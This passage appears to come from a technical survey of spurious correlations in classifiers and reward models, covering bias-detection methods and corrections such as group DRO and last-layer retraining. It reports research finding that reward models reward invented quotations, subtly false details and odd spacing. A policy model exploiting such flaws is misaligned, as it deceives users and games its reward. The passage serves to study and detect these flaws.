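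The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain why these inherited biases last. It constrains the gaps in score between answers that people have compared, and presumably few people have compared "Love" with "Freedom" as complete answers. Where there are no comparisons, the score depends on how the model generalises, which depends on where it started. More comparisons can reduce an inherited bias that the data contradict or leave open, but they will only reinforce a bias that the data contain, such as a preference for lists.

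Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, and rankings of single words may be weak evidence of how a reward model scores a page of advice. Longer answers did show similar patterns in earlier work, which is somewhat reassuring.

If the inherited leaning does carry over to full answers, it could count twice in the formula for the best policy, once through the reference model and once through the reward model. Suppose a policy and a reward model come from the same base model, which produces "Freedom" twice as often as "Love". If the reward model also scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher, then at $\beta = 0.25$ the policy will produce "Freedom" about 15 times as often as "Love". A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model would reduce the reward model's share of this effect but leave the original two-to-one leaning in place.

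## Finding out which biases a model has learned

Most of the tests described so far began with a suspicion, for instance that networks relied on backgrounds or texture. Such a test can show whether a model relies on the suspected feature, but it can't find features that few people would think to test, such as goblins. Other methods search for biases without starting from a suspected feature.

### Present, represented or used

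Someone who claims to have found a learned feature may have shown that it is present in the data, that the model represents it, or that the model's output depends on it. For example, two bird classifiers trained on the same photographs can both represent the background when only one of them uses it in its output. Suppose each computes $h_b$, which is $+1$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $h_s$, which is $+1$ if the background is water and $-1$ if it is land. One classifier outputs $h_b$, and the other outputs $h_b + 3h_s$.

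The link between water and waterbirds is equally present in the data of both classifiers. Both also represent the background, so a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's internal numbers, would find it in either. But only the classifier that outputs $h_b + 3h_s$ changes its answer when the background changes. Showing this takes an intervention, such as a counterfactual pair. (In a model this small, one could also read the answer from the weights, but a large network has too many paths from a feature to the output.)

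Counts, partial-input tests and experiments that identify an image's source dataset can show that a feature is present in the data, but a model may not use even a very strong pattern. In MultiNLI, when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the pair is usually a contradiction. *UNMASK* reports that the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high with this pattern as without it (an odds ratio of 10.01). If a third of the pairs without the pattern are contradictions, about 83% of the pairs with it are. Yet *UNMASK* could not confirm that either BERT or its successor RoBERTa depended on the pattern.

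### Grouping the mistakes

A model's mistakes are the easiest evidence of its biases to collect. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples that have no group labels. It then looks for subsets on which the classifier does badly and whose members share a recognisable feature.

It first turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures the image's content, using a model such as CLIP, which also produces comparable embeddings for text. It then sorts the images into clusters by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, so that images in a cluster tend to look alike and receive the same wrong answer. Finally, it uses the text embeddings to find words that describe each cluster. For the background classifier, the 25 waterbirds on land would ideally form one cluster, with a description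 like "bird in a forest".

To measure how often Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known subset on which the model did badly. Some of these subsets were rare in training, some broke a correlation between the label and another feature, and some had many wrong labels. Domino succeeded if enough of the ten most typical examples in a group it found came from the known subset. It found 36% of the subsets, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave the subset's exact name in 35% of cases.

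A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a bias of this kind. If Domino detects such biases 36% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 39%.

Finding a subset of images that a classifier often gets wrong doesn't explain the mistakes. If it often misclassifies photographs of birds in forests, it may be relying on backgrounds, such photographs may have been rare in training, or the people who labelled them may have made errors. The developer would have to change the backgrounds to find out whether the classifier relies on them.

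The method also works only if the model makes mistakes. If someone deleted the 50 mismatched photographs, the background classifier would get every remaining photograph right and there would be no errors to group. Singla and Feizi raise this objection to error-based methods, and their own method does not use errors.

### Asking people about internal features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examine the last layer of a ResNet50 before its output, which contains 2,048 units. They chose a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because people can more easily recognise what its units respond to. For each class $i$, they ranked the units by

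$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from that unit to the class. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class's score on average.

Online workers then judged the five highest-ranking units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each unit, they saw a definition and some examples of the class, the five images that activated the unit most, heat maps showing where in each image it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. Five workers decided whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer determined whether the feature was core or spurious.

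Of the 1,160 features, the workers judged 160 to be spurious, and these occurred in 93 of the 232 classes. One was the fingers that often appear in pictures of sticking plasters. (Singla and Feizi chose many of the classes because networks did especially well or badly on them, so the proportions may differ for ImageNet as a whole.)

For each class and feature, they then took the 65 images in the class that most activated the unit and used its heat maps to mark the relevant regions. In a check with new workers, 95% of these markings showed the intended feature. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with core or spurious regions marked, although people had inspected only a handful of images for each feature.

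This shows what one network represents and gives weight to. To test other networks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. For drakes (male ducks), noise in any of the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

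This is an intervention, and the result for drakes is hard to explain unless the network relies on their surroundings. The overall result is less clear because noise might disrupt a network's predictions wherever it appears. Adding noise to regions that no selected unit responded to would help show whether the location of the noise matters.

Singla and Feizi point out that the method misses features that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender. It probably also misses the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, because training a network to resist adversarial examples discourages it from using those patterns. An ordinary network could rely heavily on them without any of the 1,160 features revealing it.

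### Heat maps and biases that nobody suspects

Developers often look for biases with heat maps, which score each pixel in an image by how much it seems to have contributed to a single answer. If the high scores fall on a hospital's tag in an X-ray, it seems obvious that the classifier is relying on the tag.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations can reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image in one class. To check whether a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured the percentage that it then moved to the signal's class. They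 called a network "spurious" if it moved more than 85% of the images and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10%.

Four kinds of heat map were compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The comparison used structural similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. All the heat maps were for images that contained the tag.

| Kind of heat map | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
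|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether the network relies on it or ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. A bright tag on one of these maps therefore gives a developer little reason to conclude that the network has learned to use it.

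A developer who doesn't suspect a bias may never look at an image that would reveal it. A map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag, and most of the X-rays a developer inspects may have none. Reliance on blurred backgrounds was harder still to detect, even for someone who knew to look for it, because a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the network is responding to the blur or to the scenery.

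Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people not warned about spurious signals, the median for the spurious network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a SmoothGrad heat map. The normal network's median with a SmoothGrad map was 4. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the spurious network. Among people who were warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts rejected it, with a median of 2. These scores measure how sensitive a network is to concepts that the user chooses, so someone must first think of including the tag.

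*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to evaluate different kinds of explanation and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations. This is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' results. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of heat map in their study had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the spurious network and the normal one, so the maps did contain some information about the bias. But a developer usually has no unbiased copy of the network for comparison.

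### Describing preference data in words

Preference data pose a similar problem, since a collection may contain hundreds of thousands of answers and nobody knows in advance which differences between them matter. One approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features. In the form given by *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), it first computes

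$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list and $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of feature values. A second step tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{f}$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but keeps most of the values in $\mathbf{f}$ at zero, so each feature has to capture something that recurs in many examples. People can often recognise what that is, whereas a single number in $\mathbf{x}$ usually has no clear meaning.

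In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply sparse autoencoders to preference data, rather than to a language model's internal activations as researchers often do. They compute a text embedding for each of the two answers in a comparison, subtract one from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. They allow 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair.

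A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes in words how the two answers differ. To check the description, Movva and colleagues have another language model use it to label 300 new pairs, and they keep the feature only if the labels agree well enough with the feature's values. Finally, they fit a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

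They analysed seven datasets, including LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), HH-RLHF (comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), and PRISM and Community Alignment, which contain conversations about values. The table shows some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
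| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The LMArena votes against refusals show a preference that many people would not endorse. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users mostly voted for the one that complied.

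When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was generally irrelevant to the questions. People were probably rejecting a digression rather than environmentalism, since 75% of those who made the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these choices to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

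Predictions based on about four active features per pair achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some contributors to Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random.

The method can't detect a preference about something that never differs between the two answers. It would probably also miss a preference for correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics. They also note that the features may not have caused people's choices. A model can learn them anyway, but finding out whether a particular reward model has done so requires testing that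 model.

A sparse autoencoder inside a reward model shows which features the model represents. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe these features in words and sorts them by whether they are more active in answers that people prefer. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to structured analysis and calculation. But a feature's correlation with people's preferences doesn't show how much the model's score would change if someone altered the feature.

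### Proposing biases and testing them

Language models have made it practical to propose many possible biases and test each with an intervention. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers use statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

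For MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. If the researchers had relied on the tests alone, they would have made four claims about RoBERTa that the edits did not support.

The researchers also tried reviews labelled as positive or negative, where the patterns were mostly words that express an opinion. They could test five patterns on one dataset and eight on another, and none had a significant effect. They take this as a sign that the test correctly avoids flagging features that belong to the task. But the edits had to preserve the meaning of the review, so an editor would presumably have to replace "wonderful" with something like "superb". A classifier that relies on opinion words would then give the same answer as before. The result therefore shows that the classifier didn't need those particular words,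 but it may still have relied on words of that kind.

Edits can also produce false positives. When the researchers checked 100 accepted edits by hand, six had changed the correct label, and a classifier should become less confident in the original label after such an edit. By default, the editor also removes all the patterns it finds in a text together, so the effect of one pattern may be attributed to another. On a dataset of online comments, all ten patterns passed this test for BERT, but only nine passed when the editor removed one at a time.

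Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search reward models in a similar way. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, much as in the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. A feature $A$ counts as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with it, while another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answers without it:

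$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which Claude prefers the answer with the feature. The search keeps the most promising candidates, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats.

One such search, on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, began with spelling mistakes because one sampled answer had a typo. The model scored answers with spelling mistakes lower, and it scored answers with repeated words, the next variation, lower still. Extra spaces between words came next and raised the score by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, which few people would have thought to test. They raised the score by 0.41, though Claude preferred the answers with triple spaces in only 3% of pairs.

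More worryingly, the search suggested that the reward model favoured answers with invented quotations from officials when users asked about events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested subtly false details more broadly. These details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although Claude preferred the answers containing them in only about 16% of pairs.

Across 20 topics, 17 candidate biases remained after the search, a validation test with three rewriting models and a check by the researchers. On new requests, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude. The final test was strict, so the other seven may include real but weak biases. Still, a developer who trusted the validation results would have accepted seven claims that the new data did not support. The method can also miss a bias that the reward model shares with the judge. This could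 well happen with sycophancy, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model chose the sycophantic answer much more often than people did.

Plausible explanations fail even more often when nobody has filtered them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests. Adding the behaviour raised the score only 46% to 50% of the time. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of these failures, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of what a reward model responds to.

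He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to favour explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not. The share passing both rose to between 38% and 48%, so most explanations still failed at least one test.

Six candidate biases were identified from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, mentioning side topics, sounding decisive, and giving precise figures for uncertainty. Rewarding precise figures is a bias when the figures are invented, since they only make the answer look more careful, but an honest range improves an estimate.

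## Correcting classifiers by reweighting groups and comparing environments

Ordinary training produces the background classifier because the photographs it misclassifies carry only 5% of the weight in the average loss. If someone has recorded the background of every training photograph, developers can change how much weight each group gets.

### Equal weight for every group

*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training set:

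$$L_{\text{bal}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n}{n_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) = \sum_g L_g(f),$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. In the set of 1,000 bird photographs, each matching photograph gets a weight of about 2.1 and each mismatched one a weight of 40, so one mismatched photograph counts as much as 19 matching ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the background classifier has a total loss of 2, because it gets everything wrong in two groups. The rival that is right 92% of the time in every group has a loss of 0.32, so reweighting reverses the choice that ERM made.

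In the two-feature model with a noisy view of the bird, weighting the groups equally reduces the correlation $r$ between background and label to zero. The least-squares formulas then give the background a weight of zero and the bird a weight of 0.5, and the classifier is right 84% of the time in every group. On photographs like the training ones, using the background had made 95% accuracy possible. Most of the corrections below also reduce average accuracy somewhat.

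Developers can reach the same balance by drawing examples from each group equally often, or by discarding examples until the groups are the same size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA and found that the choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy. Memorisation could explain part of this effect, since extra weight does little for examples that a large network has already memorised.

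### Minimising the largest group loss

Equal weights ignore the fact that some groups are harder to learn than others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\,L_g(f).$$

The $q_g$ are weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. Training alternates between two steps. The first raises the weights of groups with high losses,

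$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The second is an ordinary step of gradient descent on the loss with the new weights. The table works through one update of the weights with $\eta = 0.5$.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | $e^{0.5 L_g}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
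| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.37 |

If the losses stayed the same, ten such updates would give waterbirds on land 97% of the weight. Normally the extra weight makes the network improve on that group, so the group's loss falls and the weight shifts to other groups. Developers use much smaller steps than 0.5. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the worst group each time, but Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually was more stable. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

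Good fixed weights, chosen in advance, cannot always replace the updates. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but a neural network's loss is not convex. A version of their counterexample has two training examples and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two examples, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third model has the lowest worst loss, but minimizing a loss with fixed weights never selects it. Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of at most half the total weight, while the third model's is 0.6 times the total weight.

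Group DRO did slightly better than sampling the groups equally on the two image datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for equal sampling. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where the groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word such as "never". Group DRO scored 77.7% there, while equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training.

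### Why group DRO needed strong regularisation

With the usual training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA it stayed at 41.1%. Its benefit was limited because the networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image in every group, so even the largest group loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting every training image. They either raised the penalty on the weights from 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or stopped training early. A network constrained in this way has to make some errors on the training images, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly after ordinary training and 97.5% after group DRO.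 On new images, group DRO's worst-group accuracy with the strong penalty was 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With early stopping, it was 86.0% and 88.3%.

The same penalty and early stopping had worsened ordinary training's results on the worst-performing group, so regularisation alone is not a correction. The type of regularisation also has to suit the model. Early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI, but a stronger penalty did not.

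The model still overfitted small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before choosing the worst, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a tunable setting. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the small group than it would based on training loss alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

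### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network with its new objective. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson show in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that this is often unnecessary. They trained ResNet50 in the ordinary way on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested it on the usual test images and on images of the same kinds of bird on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

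| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row never saw a waterbird on land during this training, yet it could recognise birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It made mistakes when a misleading background outweighed the bird.

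Their correction, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), uses this. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the last layer with a logistic regression fitted on a small set of examples with groups of equal size. In the earlier example of a classifier that outputs $h_b + 3h_s$, the background feature $h_s$ does not help predict the label in balanced data, so the new last layer relies on $h_b$ alone.

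Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the validation data, used a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and averaged ten fits, each on a different random subset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

These results imply that much of the bias in such networks is in the last layer's weights. The layers below already represent the core feature, but the network gives it too little influence. This also changes the interpretation of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks classified joined images by the digit and ignored the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated them with similar images and found that a logistic regression on the network's last features could still identify the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit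 matched the label 95% or 99% of the time.

It did this less well when the digit matched the label every time, and other evidence shows that the bias can also arise in earlier layers. Du's network, which used the digit to narrow the options, recovered only part of its accuracy when he retrained its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer. Hameed and colleagues fitted the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

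Refitting the last layer had mixed results for texture bias too. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues had used to make texture useless for classification. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on those images from the start.

Pre-training probably also contributed to the success on Waterbirds, because the ResNet50 had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that the same correction gave a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 73.2% with one CLIP model and 89.7% with another, so the quality of the existing features matters a good deal.

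### When nobody has labelled the groups

To label the groups, someone has to suspect that a model will use the background as a shortcut and then record the background of each photograph. Several methods instead infer the groups from the behaviour of a model that has learned the shortcut.

In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), as described in *Like Oil and Water* (2025), developers first train a heavily regularised model in the ordinary way and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then repeat those examples in the training set and train a second model. If the first model is the background classifier, the list contains exactly the 50 mismatched photographs, and including each one 19 times would balance the data.

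The method depends on stopping the first model's training at the right time. If training runs too long, the model memorises the exceptions and gets no training examples wrong, so the list is empty. Stopping too early also puts many ordinary photographs on the list. Mislabelled photographs can end up there too, and the second model then trains on those errors many times.

*Learning from Failure* (LfF) also trains two networks, but it uses the first to weight each example in the second network's loss instead of making a list. *GEORGE* clusters the training examples by the features that an ordinary network has learned, then runs group DRO on the clusters.

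Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason why the groups should be visible near the start of training. They study a network with one hidden layer. Early on, the core and spurious features of an example in class $c$ contribute to the output roughly in proportion to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

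Here $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two features, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with that spurious feature in the class and in the other class. For waterbirds on water, the two fractions are 0.5 and $(475-25)/1000 = 0.45$, the same proportions as in the first step of the two-feature model. If the background feature is twice as strong as the bird feature, waterbirds on water again get a positive output and waterbirds on land a negative one. The outputs for photographs labelled "waterbird" therefore form two clumps, which a clustering algorithm can separate without background labels.

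The proof requires many examples and hidden units relative to the number of inputs, and its guarantee covers nearly all examples, but not every one. The majority must also be much larger than the minority, or noise will blur the clumps together. A second theorem covers a slightly later stage. If the ratio of noise to strength is ten times smaller for the spurious feature than for the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 (ignoring some small terms) to the output for majority examples, where the target is 1. The proofs do not cover the large pre-trained networks used in most of the experiments.

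The *SPARE* method trains a network for one or two passes through the data, clusters its outputs within each class, and then trains with a new sampling rule. The rule selects each example with probability proportional to $(1/m)^\lambda$, where $m$ is the size of the example's cluster. At $\lambda = 1$, clusters of 475 and 25 photographs are equally likely to supply the next example. At $\lambda = 2$, the smaller cluster supplies it 95% of the time. SPARE sets $\lambda$ according to how clearly the clusters separate.

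SPARE did particularly well on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, go along with the type of car. Correcting one of these cues can make a model rely more on the other. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with SPARE and 55.8% with JTT. (Yang and colleagues also report that SPARE lost only 8.9 points when both cues were misleading. That does not fit the 76.9%, which implies a loss of nearly 20 points from an average of 96.6%.)

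The method also found a bias that nobody had deliberately added. In a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, one cluster of insects consisted of pictures with green leaves, and the network misclassified many frogs as insects. Resampling the clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

Fazla and Hashemi use a biased model to choose a small training set. They first train a network to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. After each pass through the data, they give example $i$ the weight

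$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right),$$

so an example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37 and one with four times that loss has a weight of 0.02. The network therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut works. They then freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before computing the loss.

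Suppose the frozen network gives the correct class a probability of 95% on matching photographs and 5% on mismatched ones. Before the second network has learned anything, the combined margin is $+2.9$ on matching photographs and $-2.9$ on mismatched ones. The formula for influence under cross-entropy then gives each matching photograph an influence of 0.05 and each mismatched one 0.95. The 950 matching photographs and the 50 mismatched ones therefore have the same total influence, 47.5, so the second network starts training as if the data were balanced.

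Fazla and Hashemi use the two networks only to score examples. The first network's average loss over training indicates how hard an example's spurious feature is, and the second's indicates how hard its core feature is. (Researchers had proposed such cumulative losses as a way to estimate, with little compute, how much a model memorises an example.) They keep mostly examples on which the shortcut fails, fill any remaining places with examples whose core features range in difficulty, and train an ordinary network on the result. With 10% of Waterbirds, this method reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy without group labels, close to the 92.7% from a random subset of the same size that was balanced using those labels.

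### Scores and the labels behind them

The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks based on ResNet50. Sagawa and colleagues measured the scores for equal sampling. Yang and colleagues report those for LfF, GEORGE and SPARE, and Kirichenko and colleagues report the rest, except the last row. The last two columns show whether a method uses group labels to train the model and whether it uses them to choose settings, such as when to stop training.

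| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | None | None |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | All training examples | Yes |
| Training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | All training examples | Yes |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | All training examples | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% | Validation examples | Yes |
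| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | None | Yes |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | None | Yes |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% | None | None |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | None | Yes, to time the clustering |
| Fazla and Hashemi, 10% of the data | 91.9% | Not tested | None | None |

Most methods presented as working without group labels still use them on the validation set to choose settings, and that choice can decide whether a method works at all. If developers chose the stopping time for JTT by average accuracy, they could easily select a model that relies on the background, for the same reason that ERM produces one.

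Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels on a validation set should train with them. Their results support this, since fitting one layer on those labels beat JTT, which used them only for tuning, by about six points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA. The examples used to fit that layer should also be new to the network. When Yang and colleagues fitted the last layer on balanced examples from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.1%, perhaps because the network had already memorised many of those faces.

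SPARE depends less on validation labels than JTT does, because its theory narrows the choice of when to cluster the examples to the first few passes through the data. Yang and colleagues had no group labels for the ImageNet pictures, so they made this choice by looking at the clusters after two, four, six and eight passes. Inspecting clusters may be easier than obtaining labels, but it would fail for features that people cannot see.

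### Comparing environments

Developers who don't know the spurious feature may still know where each example came from. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this information. An *environment* is a set of examples collected under the same conditions, such as the scans from one hospital. IRM tries to find a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment, as *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) explains. In bird photographs, for example, the relation between the bird's shape and its label should be the same everywhere, but the relation between the background and the label may vary from one photographer to another.

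Solving this problem exactly is hard, so developers usually replace it with a penalty. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes the common version, which fixes the final classifier at the number 1 and measures how far that is from the best choice in each environment. For a model with output $f$ and average loss $R^e$ in environment $e$, training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw}\, R^e(w f)\,\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

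The derivative is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose that, in the two-feature model, half of the photographs come from a source where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so $r = 0.9$, and half from one where it matches 80% of the time, so $r = 0.6$. The core feature again has noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. Ordinary training on all the photographs gives the bird a weight of 0.30 and the background a weight of 0.52. The loss on the first source would fall if the model scaled its output up, because the background is more reliable there than in the pooled data. The loss on the second would fall if the model scaled its output down, so neither derivative is zero.

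With squared error, the penalty disappears in an environment when

$$w_c + w_s r = (1+\sigma^2)\,w_c^2 + w_s^2 + 2 w_c w_s r.$$

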